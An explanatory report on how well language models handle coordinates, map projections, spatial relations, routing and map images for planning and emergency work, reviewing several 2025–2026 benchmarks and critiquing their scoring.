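# How well language models handle maps and locations in planning and emergency work

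## Coordinates, maps and the work that depends on them

A language model is an AI system trained on text to produce text. The term now usually includes vision-language models, which also accept images such as maps or satellite photographs. Current uses of these models include navigation assistants, mapping software, travel planning and emergency response, according to *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), a set of 57,800 test questions about coordinates.

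All of these jobs depend on where things are, and specialised software has handled such questions for decades. A geographic information system (GIS) stores map data as coordinates and computes distances, areas, overlaps and routes from them. A language model works differently, and it can state a wrong distance as fluently as a right one. A wrong result that looks valid and triggers no warning is called a silent error. Silent errors matter more here than obvious ones because a planner or dispatcher will act on them.

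### Zoning, routing and disaster response

Zoning and land-use planning determine what owners may build and where. A typical question is whether any part of the parcel at 12 Mill Lane lies in the flood zone and whether the owner may add a second house. Answering it requires the outlines of the parcel and the flood zone, the zoning district, and the text of the local ordinance.

Routing means finding a way through a road network. A dispatcher might ask, "With the river bridge closed, what is the fastest way for an ambulance to reach the hospital from the Mill Lane station?" The answer depends less on the shape of the land than on which roads connect, which are open and which the ambulance can use.

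In disaster response, the question may be about a picture, such as "Which buildings in this morning's satellite image did the flood destroy, and what are their addresses?" The model can raise a false alarm by reporting damage or danger that isn't there, which sends a crew to a dry street, or it can miss real damage or danger, so no crew is sent.

### Latitude, longitude and distance

Latitude is the angle north or south of the equator, from 0 to 90 degrees. Longitude is the angle east or west of a reference line near Greenwich, from 0 to 180 degrees. Software usually writes south and west as negative numbers, so the town of Djenné in Mali is at latitude 13.90608, longitude −4.55332.

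Latitude and longitude are angles, and the distance a degree covers on the ground varies. A degree of latitude hardly changes, from 110.6 km at the equator to 111.7 km at the poles, according to Ohio University's *Locational systems*. A degree of longitude shrinks towards the poles, where the north–south lines meet. HCL Software's *Geographic coordinate system* gives 111.321 km at the equator and 55.802 km at 60 degrees of latitude. The length roughly halves because, on a sphere, a degree of longitude is its length at the equator times the cosine of the latitude, and the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. A box measuring 0.01 by 0.01 degrees is therefore close to square in Nairobi and about twice as tall as it is wide in Helsinki.

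Each decimal place in a coordinate also corresponds to a distance on the ground. *How Far is a Degree?*, from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, puts a thousandth of a degree at 111 metres along a north–south line and a hundred-thousandth at 1.1 metres. Rounding a latitude to two places can move a point by more than half a kilometre. But extra digits do not make a position more accurate, and a language model can give six decimal places for a location that is only a guess. *The GeoJSON Format* (Butler, Daly and colleagues, 2016), the standard for a common map-data format, forbids software from treating the number of digits as a measure of certainty.

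To get the distance between two points, one has to allow for the curve of the Earth. The usual tool is the haversine formula, which Truong and colleagues use to work out their correct answers. It takes two steps:

$$h = \sin^2 u + \cos\phi_1 \cos\phi_2 \sin^2 v, \qquad d = 2R \arcsin\sqrt{h}$$

Here $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the latitudes of the two points, $u$ is half the difference in latitude, and $v$ is half the difference in longitude. $R$ is the radius of the Earth, about 6,371 km, and $d$ is the distance. The square root of $h$ is half the length of a straight tunnel between the points, measured in Earth radii. The arcsine converts this to half the angle between the points as seen from the centre of the Earth, and multiplying by $2R$ gives the distance over the surface. The two cosines reduce the east–west part because a degree of longitude gets shorter towards the poles.

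Take Djenné and Parbhani, a city in India at latitude 19.26855, longitude 76.77081.

- The latitudes differ by 5.36247 degrees. Half of that is 2.68124 degrees, and its squared sine is 0.0022.
- The longitudes differ by 81.32413 degrees. Half of that is 40.66207 degrees, and its squared sine is 0.4246.
- The cosines of the two latitudes are 0.9707 and 0.9440, so the east–west part is 0.9707 × 0.9440 × 0.4246 = 0.3890.
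- The sum is 0.3912, its square root is 0.6255, and the arcsine of that is 0.6758 radians.
- Twice the Earth's radius is 12,742 km. Multiplying, without rounding along the way, gives 8,610.5 km.

Plotting the two towns on squared paper and counting 111 km for every degree gives about 9,050 km, which is 5% too long, and the error grows for pairs further from the equator. The haversine formula can also be wrong by up to about 0.5%, or 50 metres on a 10 km ambulance trip, because the Earth is slightly flattened. Surveyors use more exact formulas that account for this.

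### Projections and coordinate reference systems

A map projection is a mathematical rule for drawing the curved Earth on a flat surface. The United States Geological Survey's *How much distance does a degree, minute, and second cover* notes that every flat map misrepresents the surface in some way. Web mapping services mostly use Web Mercator, which stretches the map by one over the cosine of the latitude. At 60 degrees north, the scale is twice that at the equator, so an area measured directly from the screen is four times too large.

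A map projection requires an ellipsoid, which is a smooth shape that approximates the Earth, and a datum, which fixes the ellipsoid's position relative to the real ground. The National Library of Scotland's *Coordinate Reference Systems* calls the projection, ellipsoid and datum together a coordinate reference system. In practice, this system is the convention that ties a pair of numbers to a place, including the units and order of the numbers.

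Britain's coordinate system, as described by EDINA, a data centre at the University of Edinburgh, combines a model of the Earth's shape from 1830, a projection centred on 2 degrees west, and a flat grid laid over the result. Positions are given in metres east and then metres north of a corner near the Isles of Scilly. Much of the rest of the world uses the Universal Transverse Mercator system (UTM), which divides the globe into 60 zones, each 6 degrees of longitude wide and with its own grid in metres. The zone number is found by adding 180 to the longitude, dividing by 6, dropping the fraction and adding 1. The town of Myaydo in Myanmar, at longitude 95.21512, is in zone 46, and its position there is 732,669 metres east and 2,143,081 metres north. Those two numbers don't identify a place without the zone, because every zone has a point with the same coordinates.

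Even plain latitude and longitude need this care. Ordnance Survey's *Myths about coordinate systems* says that the same coordinates can refer to points more than 200 metres apart, depending on which commonly used system they belong to. USGS reports that moving from the 1927 datum to the 1983 one shifts positions in the mainland United States by 10 to 100 metres. An error of that size can put a house on the wrong side of a flood zone boundary.

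### Polygons and the relations between them

A GIS stores a parcel, a flood zone or an evacuation area as a polygon, a closed boundary written as a list of coordinates. In the format Butler and colleagues define, the list ends with its first point, so a square takes five positions. Their sample square is (100, 0), (101, 0), (101, 1), (100, 1), (100, 0). Longitude comes first in each pair, the reverse of the usual spoken order, and swapping them can put a point on another continent. A second boundary inside the first marks a hole, such as an island of dry ground in a flooded area.

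Once the boundary is in the database, measurement is routine. *Spatial Queries*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used spatial database PostGIS, includes a query that calculates the area of the Canadian city of Prince George as 32,658 hectares. Another adds up the length of all the roads wholly inside each town.

Many planning questions need no measurement at all. They concern topology, the relations between places that would survive if someone moved, turned or enlarged the whole map. Four of them cover most of what can happen between a parcel and a flood zone:

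- Inside: the whole parcel lies within the flood zone.
- Touches: the parcel and the flood zone share some boundary but no ground, as two neighbouring parcels do.
- Overlaps: part of the parcel is in the flood zone and part is out of it, and the flood zone carries on beyond the parcel.
- Disjoint: the two share nothing, not even a point on their edges.

To determine how two shapes relate, PostGIS divides each into interior, boundary and exterior, then checks how each part of one shape meets each part of the other, for nine comparisons in total. If the interiors never meet but the boundaries do, the shapes touch.

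Spatial databases define words like "overlaps" more narrowly than everyday English does. In Penn State's *Spatial Relationship and Measurement Functions*, a page from a university course on spatial databases, "overlaps" excludes cases where one shape completely contains the other. A planner who asks for every parcel that overlaps the flood zone will get the parcels partly inside it but miss those completely inside. The right request is "intersects", which is true whenever the shapes share any space. For a road that runs exactly along a county line, "contains" returns false and "covers" returns true, so someone has to decide which of the two a rule means.

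### Roads as a graph

For routing, a GIS turns the road map into a graph, with junctions as nodes and the stretches of road between them as edges. Each edge has a value that the routing minimizes, such as length or driving time, and may also have a direction (for one-way streets) or a height or weight limit. Two roads that cross on a drawing may be unconnected in the graph, because one runs over the other on a bridge.

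Suppose an ambulance station has one road to junction A, which takes 3 minutes, and another to junction B, which takes 2. The hospital is 4 minutes from A, over the river bridge, and 6 minutes from B by another road. The standard method, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outwards from the start and always extends the quickest unfinished route. It reaches B at minute 2 and records a possible arrival at the hospital at minute 8. It then reaches A at minute 3 and finds a way to arrive at minute 7. No unfinished route can be quicker, so it stops. If the bridge closes and the operator deletes the bridge road from the graph, the algorithm returns the 8-minute route through B. It guarantees the quickest route only through the graph it is given, so if nobody deletes that road, it will still send the ambulance to the closed bridge.

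The haversine formula cannot replace any of this. A hospital 500 metres away across a river may be several kilometres off by road.

### From names and old maps to coordinates

Geocoding turns an address or place name into coordinates, which people rarely use when they ask about a place. For example, the Google Maps service gave Truong and colleagues a latitude of 13.5163 south and a longitude of 71.9779 west for Cusco Cathedral in Peru. However, many places share a name. GeoNames, the public database of places behind Truong and colleagues' questions, has 34 entries for Springfield and 847 names that occur at least four times. It also stores each city as a single point, regardless of the city's size. Address services can be similarly imprecise, since many return the middle of the street or postcode area when they cannot find the house.

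Georeferencing does the equivalent job for pictures, placing a scanned map or an aerial photograph in its correct position on a modern map. An operator picks control points, features such as street corners that show up in the scan and have known coordinates. In the simplest case the software then fits two equations,

$$E = a + bx + cy, \qquad N = d + ex + fy$$

where $x$ and $y$ are a point's position in the scan and $E$ and $N$ are its coordinates east and north. Three control points are enough to fix the six unknown numbers. A careful operator adds more, because with only three the fit is always perfect on paper and gives no hint that one of the points was wrong.

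### The overlap score

When a model draws a flood zone or traces a zoning district from an old plan, testers need to say how close it came. The common measure is the overlap score, which specialists call intersection over union. It is the area the two polygons share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{overlap score} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

The score ranges from 0, for polygons that share no ground, to 1, for a perfect match. If the true flood zone is one kilometre square and a copy of the right size sits 100 metres too far east, the two share 0.9 square kilometres and together cover 1.1, so the score is 0.82.

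The score's main fault for emergency work is that it weights every square metre equally. A model that traces a 1,000-hectare evacuation area perfectly except for one missing hectare at the edge scores 0.999, even if that hectare contains a nursing home. The score also doesn't distinguish near misses from large errors, since a polygon just across the street from the true one gets 0, as would one on the wrong continent.

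### Memory, map image and tool use

A language model can answer a location question from memory, from a map image or by tool use.

A model answering from memory has only the words of the question and what training left in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. If the question supplies coordinates, the model may work through the haversine formula in writing, but it still generates each intermediate figure as text. A GIS looks up the stored points, runs the formula as program code and returns the same figure every time. If a town is missing from its tables, the GIS finds nothing, but a model can still produce a plausible position. Truong and colleagues consider memory alone worth studying because some users work offline, need an answer at once or cannot send private data to an outside service.

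A model given a map as an image receives a grid of coloured pixels. A GIS draws such images from its coordinates and never has to read them back, but the model has to match blue hatching to the legend, read street names and judge which side of a line a small outline falls on. Drawing the map also loses precision. If each pixel covers ten metres of ground, a boundary line two pixels wide covers a twenty-metre strip, and the image doesn't show where in that strip the boundary runs.

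Tool use means the model calls outside software, such as a GIS, a routing service or code it has written itself. Hojati and Feick (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show the difference by asking each question in two forms. In one, they asked the model to explain how to solve a problem, such as finding the area of a triangle from the longitudes and latitudes of its corners. In the other, they asked it to write a database query for the same problem, which they then ran in PostGIS. Because PostGIS does the arithmetic in the second form, the arithmetic is as accurate as a GIS analyst's.

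The model still controls everything but the arithmetic: which map layer to open, which function to call, which coordinate reference system to use, and what to tell the user about the result. A human analyst makes the same choices and can also get them wrong. Penn State's query for features within two miles of the Empire State Building first converts latitude and longitude to a New York grid in feet. Without that step, the database would compare degrees with feet.

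One answer can combine information from an image, the model's memory and an external tool. If a dispatcher pastes in a screenshot of road closures, the model might read the bridge's name from the picture, fill in the town from memory and call a routing service for the route. The reply looks the same whether or not the model called the service, so the dispatcher cannot tell where the route came from unless the system records its tool calls.

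## Text tests of coordinates, distances and spatial relations

In the tests in this section, models answer from memory, without map images or outside software, but can write out their working first. The strongest models tested in early 2026 calculated the distance between two coordinates almost perfectly but could rarely name the town at a coordinate.

### Calculation and place knowledge in GPSBench

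Truong and colleagues scored these two abilities separately. Nine of their 17 tasks need only arithmetic on coordinates, such as finding a distance, the area of a polygon, or a bearing (the starting direction of the shortest path, in degrees clockwise from north). The other eight need knowledge of the world, such as which town lies at a point or which of four cities is nearest to a fifth. Each task has 1,020 questions. The 14 models were all available in January 2026, and most ran with extended reasoning set to low or off, which probably made them somewhat less accurate on long calculations.

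The 14 models averaged 57.8% on calculation and 67.7% on place knowledge. GPT-5.1 reversed the pattern, with 84.4% and 72.0%. Here are some of the individual tasks, in per cent:

| Task | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mean of 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 90.6 |
| Bearing | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 84.5 | 77.6 |
| Converting to another coordinate system | 90.8 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 20.7 | 39.3 |
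| Finding a point partway along a path | 71.4 | 52.1 | 11.4 | 2.6 | 16.1 |
| Polygon area | 43.4 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Naming the country at a coordinate | 81.1 | 96.5 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| Naming the town at a coordinate | 12.9 | 23.0 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 7.3 |

(GPT-5.1's figure for towns is uncertain. Truong and colleagues print 12.9% in one table and 2.5% in another, with GPT-5-mini's score swapped to match. A third table, for coordinates without added noise, has GPT-5.1 at 13.1%, so 12.9% is probably right.)

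Models score lower on calculation tasks that take more steps. Calculating a distance takes one formula, but finding a point partway along a path means converting both ends to three-dimensional vectors, interpolating between them and converting back, and small errors build up. GPT-4.1 used the right method to find the midpoint between a Chicago neighbourhood and a town in Venezuela, but its answer was about 8 km off.

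Polygon area is harder still. One test question uses a triangle with corners in Morocco and Tunisia and an area of 30,829 km². Treating the triangle as flat gives about 54,000 km², because on a sphere the long side curves towards the opposite corner, which greatly reduces the area. A model therefore has to do the spherical calculation rather than approximate it. For a polygon in eastern Australia, GPT-4.1 named the correct formula but wrote that an "approximate calculation yields" 2,200,000 km², when the true area is 371,518 km².

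Some of the errors would be hard for a user to spot. The UTM grid adds 10,000,000 metres to positions south of the equator to keep them positive, so the Kenyan town of Ngong is at 9,850,361 metres north. GPT-4.1 dropped a digit and gave 985,045. Anyone who read that as a position north of the equator would end up in Ethiopia, more than 1,100 km away. In another question, GPT-4.1 converted every digit correctly but swapped the letters N and E. Anyone who trusted the letters would get a valid coordinate in southern France instead of Somalia, although Truong and colleagues call the result invalid.

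On place knowledge, the models usually got the country right but named a larger town nearby. Given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, the capital of Ondo State. The 7.3% average is somewhat harsh, because the database has one point per town and a model gets no credit for naming the adjoining municipality. In emergency work, though, that error could still send an ambulance to the wrong place.

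Truong and colleagues also shifted the coordinates at random, typically by 10 metres to 1 km, and found that scores barely changed. They take this as evidence that the models really understand coordinates rather than having memorised them in pairs with names. That conclusion seems too strong, because a shift of 1 km rarely moves a point into another country, and accuracy at the town level was already too low to fall much.

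Extra training didn't solve the problem either. When Truong and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B on their own questions, its polygon-area score rose from 0% to 25.9%. But its scores fell from 99.7% to 74.5% for grouping cities by continent and from 90.5% to 78.2% for bearings.

### Large errors behind a high average

For numerical tasks, Truong and colleagues define the score as one minus the average percentage error. GPT-5.1's 99.9% on distance therefore means an average error of about 0.1%. If every answer were off by 0.1%, a 10 km trip would be wrong by 10 metres, which hardly matters. But 1,019 perfect answers and one distance double the true figure would also score 99.9%. An emergency service needs to know whether a model is always slightly off or occasionally very wrong, and it can't learn that from the average.

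The distance task also leaves out short trips, such as an ambulance journey across town, because every pair of points in it is at least 50 km apart.

The same arithmetic can make a low-scoring model look worse than it is. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.0% on polygon area, but they may still have got some areas right. GPT-4.1's Australian answer was 492% too high. If one answer in five were that far off and the rest were perfect, the score would be below 2%.

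It is also unclear which scoring rule produced which number. The paper's appendix describes a different rule, which counts a distance as correct if it is within 5 km or 5%, whichever is larger. The regional distance scores range from 74.6% to 83.3%, yet the overall average is 90.6%. No weighting of the regions can produce an average that high, so the two sets of figures must use different rules or different questions.

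### Errors in the printed answers

In one example, a summary table gives the direction from a point in Portugal to a point in Kenya as "West", although Kenya is to the south-east. Most of this error comes from shortening the prompt, which swapped the two points. The full prompt, in the appendix, runs from Kenya to Portugal. The table also gives 30,829 km² as the area of a triangle with corners in Tanzania, India and China, which actually covers about 850,000 km². The smaller figure is correct for the triangle in the full prompt, which has corners in Morocco and Tunisia.

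But "West" is doubtful even for the full prompt. The paper's own formula gives a bearing of about 321 degrees, or north-west, from the Kenyan point to the Portuguese one. The only answer choices are north, south, east and west, and north is the closest. West is the better answer only if one compares degrees of latitude and longitude as if on a flat grid, where the Portuguese point is 42.7 degrees west and 40.2 degrees north of the Kenyan one.

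The scores suggest that this is not an isolated case. GPT-5-mini scored 99.8% on computing bearings but only 46.6% on choosing among four directions, a task that uses the same kind of coordinates and that Truong and colleagues designed to be easy. A model that can compute the bearing should not get half of these questions wrong unless something is wrong with the options or the answers. The low average on this task (53.6%) is therefore weak evidence that models confuse directions. The version with place names instead of coordinates (51.8%) offers the same four options and may have the same fault.

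A few other low scores look like format problems. Mistral Small picked the nearest of four cities 0.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.5% on grouping cities by continent, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 96.5%. Another question asks which of five towns is the geographic outlier. The official answer is Rye, meaning the one in Australia, but the question gives no country, and GPT-4.1 reasonably took it to be the English town.

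The poor results on town names and polygon area are more trustworthy because the town names come straight from a database, the printed area is correct, and the example errors are real mistakes.

### Regional gaps

Truong and colleagues found that place knowledge varies much more by region than calculation does. On the place-knowledge tasks, the models averaged 75.8% for North America and 59.6% for East Asia. On naming the town at a coordinate, they scored 14.7% in North America and 11.0% in Western Europe, against 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. Distance scores don't follow this pattern, with the highest in the Middle East and the lowest in Oceania. This makes sense because the haversine formula is the same everywhere, while the amount of text about each place varies.

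In *UrbanGeoEval*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside cities. They generated about 54,000 multiple-choice questions from the open map database OpenStreetMap, covering addresses, roads, land use and nearby places in 18 cities. GPT-4o, the best of the five models they report for this part, got 54.6% right. It scored 65% in San Francisco, 42% in Tokyo and 37% in New Delhi.

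The geographic bias that Bao and colleagues call severe is severe mostly in GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B scored 51% in San Francisco and 49% in both Tokyo and New Delhi. An agency in Delhi therefore can't assume that the model with the best global average is the best for Delhi.

### Asking the same question in reverse

If a model answers that one place is east of another, it should also answer that the first is not west of the second. Two related studies tested models on such relations between British wards, the small districts that elect local councillors.

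*GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses official ward boundaries to build 26,000 yes/no questions and 13,000 multiple-choice questions about direction, distance and topology, alone or in combination. Two small models, LLaMA-8B and Mistral-7B, scored 52–63% on questions about a single relation and below 35% on questions that combined three. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes/no questions. Both models also tended to favour particular answer options whatever the question.

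Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, followed this up by testing eight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They paired each question with its opposite, such as "Is X east of Y?" and "Is X west of Y?", and measured consistency, which is how often a model got both right. A model that always says yes and a model that guesses at random both get half the questions right, but the first has a consistency of zero and the second 25%.

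Several of the models come close to either repeating the same answer or guessing at random. On yes/no questions, Qwen3-1.7B had 49.1% accuracy and 0.3% consistency, so it nearly always gave the same answer to a question and its opposite. Llama-3.1-8B had 55.0% accuracy and 25.7% consistency, about what random guessing would give. On multiple-choice questions, Llama's accuracy rose to 71.7% and its consistency to 48.7%.

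In tests by Radouane and colleagues, asking the models to reason step by step made all eight more consistent on yes/no questions but less consistent on multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B's consistency on yes/no questions rose from 10.8% to 41.0%. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning is largely ineffective, but their results are more mixed than that. The only general lesson I would draw about reasoning is that the form of the question matters a great deal.

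Some of the errors on distance arose because the questions didn't say what counted as "close". The limit in the official answers was 47.76 km between wards, but Llama answered yes/no questions as if it were about 17 km, which is reasonable for British wards. When Radouane and colleagues rescored Llama's answers with the 17 km limit, its accuracy on distance rose by 7.6 points to 70.0%. A planner who asks for schools "close to" a chemical plant should give the distance in metres.

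### Inside, touching and overlapping

Xie, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intrinsic Geospatial Topological Reasoning in LLMs*, tested topological reasoning with US states and time zones, which appear in any model's training data. They wrote 160 questions, 20 for each of eight relations, and gave no coordinates. Some questions use only part of a state, or several time zones joined together. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

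Each question came in three versions: on its own, with definitions of the eight relations, and with those definitions plus instructions to work step by step.

| Model | Question alone | With definitions | With definitions and steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 66.9% | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| o3-mini | 66.3% | 75.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
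| DeepSeek-Chat | 27.5% | 21.9% | 25.6% |

The three models at the top all specialise in reasoning, and definitions helped them a lot. They did little for the other two.

The models had particular trouble with "covers" and "covered by", which they confused with "contains" and "within". Xie and colleagues attribute this to the everyday meanings of the words. Another possible reason is that their test defines the terms differently from PostGIS, a spatial database extension. In the test, a region inside another is "within" it only if their boundaries don't touch, and "covered by" it if they do. In PostGIS, a parcel inside a flood zone and touching its edge is both within the zone and covered by it. A model that had learned the PostGIS definitions would lose marks on the test.

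Vocabulary doesn't explain other mistakes. When the right answer was "disjoint" and a model got it wrong, it answered "overlaps" about 80% of the time. For a land parcel and a flood zone, that would be a false alarm. Models also sometimes answered "disjoint" when one region was within another, which would be a missed warning. In some answers, the model correctly explained that two boundaries touched but gave a final label that contradicted its explanation.

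A model may do better if it receives the shapes themselves. Ji, Gao and colleagues gave models formal geometric data in a 2025 study that Xie and colleagues cite. In the second part of their benchmark, Bao and colleagues also wrote out places as points, roads as lists of coordinates and areas as rings of 4 to 10 points, then asked 3,148 questions about them. In one task, the model has to say whether two roads connect, whether a road crosses an area, or how two areas relate.

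The 18 models' answers to this task averaged 5.9 on a scale that appears to run to 10. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 8.0, but it did better on distance (10.0) and direction (9.7). Bao and colleagues report that models often failed to reconstruct a shape from its coordinates, and so misjudged how it related to its neighbours.

The overall scores need careful reading because they combine marks for answers with marks for written reasoning, which doesn't help a dispatcher if the direction is wrong. GPT-4o's overall score across all tasks was 74.3%, but on the direction task it averaged 1.8 for its answers and 11.7 for its reasoning.

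### Formal spatial reasoning

*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) contains 1,806 questions about abstract regions, points and time intervals rather than real places. The questions use nine formal systems, each with a fixed set of relations. For example, suppose a parcel lies inside a flood zone and touches its edge, and the flood zone borders a school district without overlapping it. The parcel could then either touch the district or be separate from it, and a correct answer must list both possibilities and no others.

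Other questions ask for the reverse of a relation, or for its "neighbours", the relations that could come next if one of the shapes gradually moved or changed form. Cohn and Blackwell tested 32 models, and the best, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, got 92% right.

GPT-5.1, which came top in calculation on GPSBench, got 22%, probably because it wrote so little before answering. It used an average of 24 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, while its predecessor GPT-5 used 4,149 and scored 90%. GPT-5.1 automatically adjusts how much it reasons, and it apparently did almost no reasoning on these questions. A score therefore applies only to the setting at which the model was tested, and an agency that changes the setting can't rely on the old score.

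RCC-8 is the most relevant of the nine systems for planning, and its eight relations are much the same as those Xie and colleagues used. GPT-5 did best on it, with 74, 75 and 77 correct out of 80 in three runs. Of its 14 mistakes, 13 were about neighbours, which planners seldom need, and only one was in combining two relations. On this evidence, a strong model with time to reason can handle basic topology when someone states the facts correctly.

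Questions about shapes with hollows were much harder. RCC-22 is a more detailed system that also records whether one region lies in a hollow of another, as a dry parcel might lie in one of the many bends of a real flood zone. GPT-5.2 answered 78% of the RCC-22 questions correctly on average, but got only 67% right in all three runs.

Stronger models also tend to make different mistakes. When combining relations, most models left out possibilities they should have listed, but five of the six best more often added impossible ones. For flood risk, adding extra possibilities is safer because it leads to an unnecessary check rather than a missed danger. Some models also invented relations that don't exist in the system. A program could catch those, but not a wrong answer that uses a valid name.

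Cohn and Blackwell point out that existing logic software would answer every question correctly if someone translated the questions into its notation. One run of GPT-5.2 at high effort cost $77.28, and the model still answered 8% of the questions incorrectly.

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the newest OpenAI model in any of these tests. OpenAI's models improved from 6% to 92% on QSTRBench in two years, so current models probably score higher than the figures here, at least on calculation and formal reasoning. It is less clear how much they have improved at naming small towns. Truong and colleagues have published their questions and code, so an agency can run the test on the model it plans to use.

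### Location knowledge inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. Researchers can look for location knowledge in these numbers with a probe, a simple separate program that predicts something from them, such as a latitude. They record the numbers for many questions or place names and train the probe on them, leaving the model unchanged. If the probe also predicts accurately on new examples, the numbers contained that information.

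According to Radouane and colleagues, Gurnee and Tegmark found in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024) that models store latitude and longitude internally, and that one can predict a map of places from what they store. This suggests that models learn something about the layout of the world from text alone.

Radouane and colleagues used probes to test whether a model's internal numbers reveal which kind of relation a question is about (direction, distance, topology or some combination). For the Llama and Qwen models, the probes were right more than 99.9% of the time, but only about 76% of the time on wards from a different region. For the Mistral models, they were right 53–58% of the time, even without the change of region. The high scores are less impressive than they look because a question about direction contains a word like "north", which a probe could detect even if nothing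 in the model represents where any ward is.

Such knowledge helped little in a further experiment. Radouane and colleagues put the coordinates, distance and bearing of the wards into the prompt, along with the limit for "close", so that a question about distance required only comparing two numbers. Even so, the largest average improvement for any model was 1.9 points in accuracy and 3 points in consistency, and most yes/no scores stayed near 50%.

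Larger models can make better use of supplied coordinates. Truong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten questions of a kind people get wrong when they compare the locations of countries instead of cities. Toronto, for instance, is south of Portland, Oregon, although Canada is north of the United States. GPT-4.1 got seven right from memory and all ten when given coordinates. On 66 more varied questions about real places, coordinates raised its score only from 50 to 54.

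A model can store a location and still give a wrong answer for several reasons. It may not use the information when it answers, even if a probe shows that the information is present. The stored position may also be too coarse. Truong and colleagues gave models a town's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. On average, the models came within a tenth of a degree, about 11 km at the equator, only 8.3% of the time. Even with exact positions, the model still has to do the calculation, and a single dropped digit can ruin the result.

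Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Symbolic to Geometric* that language models match patterns in words about space and have no built-in way to represent continuous space or compute with it. They propose a model that takes locations as a separate kind of input and encodes each shape's form and position as a list of numbers. GPT-5.1's distance and bearing scores are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this argument, because it got those answers from coordinates written as ordinary text. Its score of 43.4% on polygon area fits the argument better.

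## Tests of reading map images

The tests described so far gave models only text, but planners and emergency crews often have only a picture, such as a flood map in a PDF or a screenshot of road closures. Models from 2025 read such pictures much worse than people do. Newer models have narrowed the gap and recognise most symbols and labels, but they can still attach a label to the wrong line or draw a wrong conclusion from a map they have read correctly.

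### What reading a map involves

Suppose a planner has a printed flood map and wants to know whether a school lies in the high-risk zone, and how far it is from the nearest shelter. Answering takes several steps:

1. Find the legend, the box that explains the map's colours and symbols, and match the blue hatching to the right entry.
2. Read the labels and work out which building, road or line each one belongs to.
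3. Follow the edge of the hatched zone and judge which side of it the school is on.
4. Measure the gap between school and shelter and convert it to metres with the scale bar.
5. Check the north arrow before giving a direction, because north isn't always at the top.
6. If the shelters are on a second map, find a feature that both maps show, such as a road junction, and use it to line them up.

A model can overlook or misread part of a map, such as hatching or a number. It can also see everything correctly but reason wrongly, for instance by placing a school inside a zone when the two only touch. Many errors fall between these, when the model sees a mark correctly but links it to the wrong thing. A sharper image helps only when the model has overlooked or misread something.

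### Questions from real reports

*FRIEDA* (Pyo, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses maps from 210 public documents, including planning reports, environmental assessments and files from FEMA, the US disaster agency. The maps come from 32 countries, though half of the 500 questions use American ones. GPT-4 and o3 drafted the questions, and two researchers checked them against the maps. One question asks which of three levee sections contains the police station in Hoquiam, Washington.

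About 83% of the questions require the legend, and 60% require more than one map. Models answer in their own words instead of picking from a list. A distance counts as correct if it is within 20% of the true value. A direction counts if it is off by no more than one of the eight compass points, so "north-east" is accepted when the answer is "north".

The test has two settings. In the direct setting, the model gets only the maps it needs. In the contextual setting, it also gets other maps from nearby pages, for an average of 9.5 in total, and has to pick out the relevant ones. These are the direct results, in per cent:

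| Relation in the question | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing a border | 89.0 | 32.4 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| Distance | 78.3 | 25.3 | 27.5 | 23.1 |
| Same place on two maps | 89.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Crossing or overlapping | 85.5 | 28.8 | 31.3 | 22.5 |
| Direction | 91.8 | 71.6 | 69.3 | 56.8 |
| Inside | 88.1 | 35.3 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
| All 500 questions | 84.9 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 31.6 |

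The direction scores are inflated because the scoring accepts three of the eight compass points, so random guessing would get 37.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 31% right on the 417 questions whose answer isn't a compass direction.

The human score is also somewhat inflated. Pyo and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of its three annotators gave the official answer, so the human average couldn't fall much below 67%, however hard the maps were. Most of the 11 annotators also had map expertise, and they could use a ruler and a calculator. The gap is still real, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46% on the 297 questions that all three annotators got right.

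Adding irrelevant maps made little difference. In this contextual setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.6% and GPT-5 scored 37.0%. Pyo and colleagues conclude that finding the right map isn't the main difficulty. That is probably true when the model is given ten maps, but their documents contain about 80 map images each, so a planner who uploads a whole report is giving the model a harder task.

Scores also varied by subject. GPT-5 got 54% on disaster reports and 35% on city planning documents, while people scored 83% and 87%. Standard formats may make the disaster maps easier for GPT-5 to read, since most of them come from a single agency.

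### Which steps failed

To find out where the errors arose, Pyo and colleagues examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers to questions on which all three annotators had agreed. They assigned each answer one main cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
| --- | --- |
| Matching a colour or symbol to the wrong legend entry | 25.6% |
| Failing to line up two or more maps | 23.8% |
| Confusing spatial relations, such as touching and inside | 16.5% |
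| Misusing the scale | 9.8% |
| Picking the wrong place or name from the labels | 8.9% |
| Miscounting | 6.7% |
| Pointing to the wrong shape or area | 3.7% |
| Ignoring a tilted north arrow | 3.1% |
| Swapping the two places in the question, or inventing something | 3.0% |

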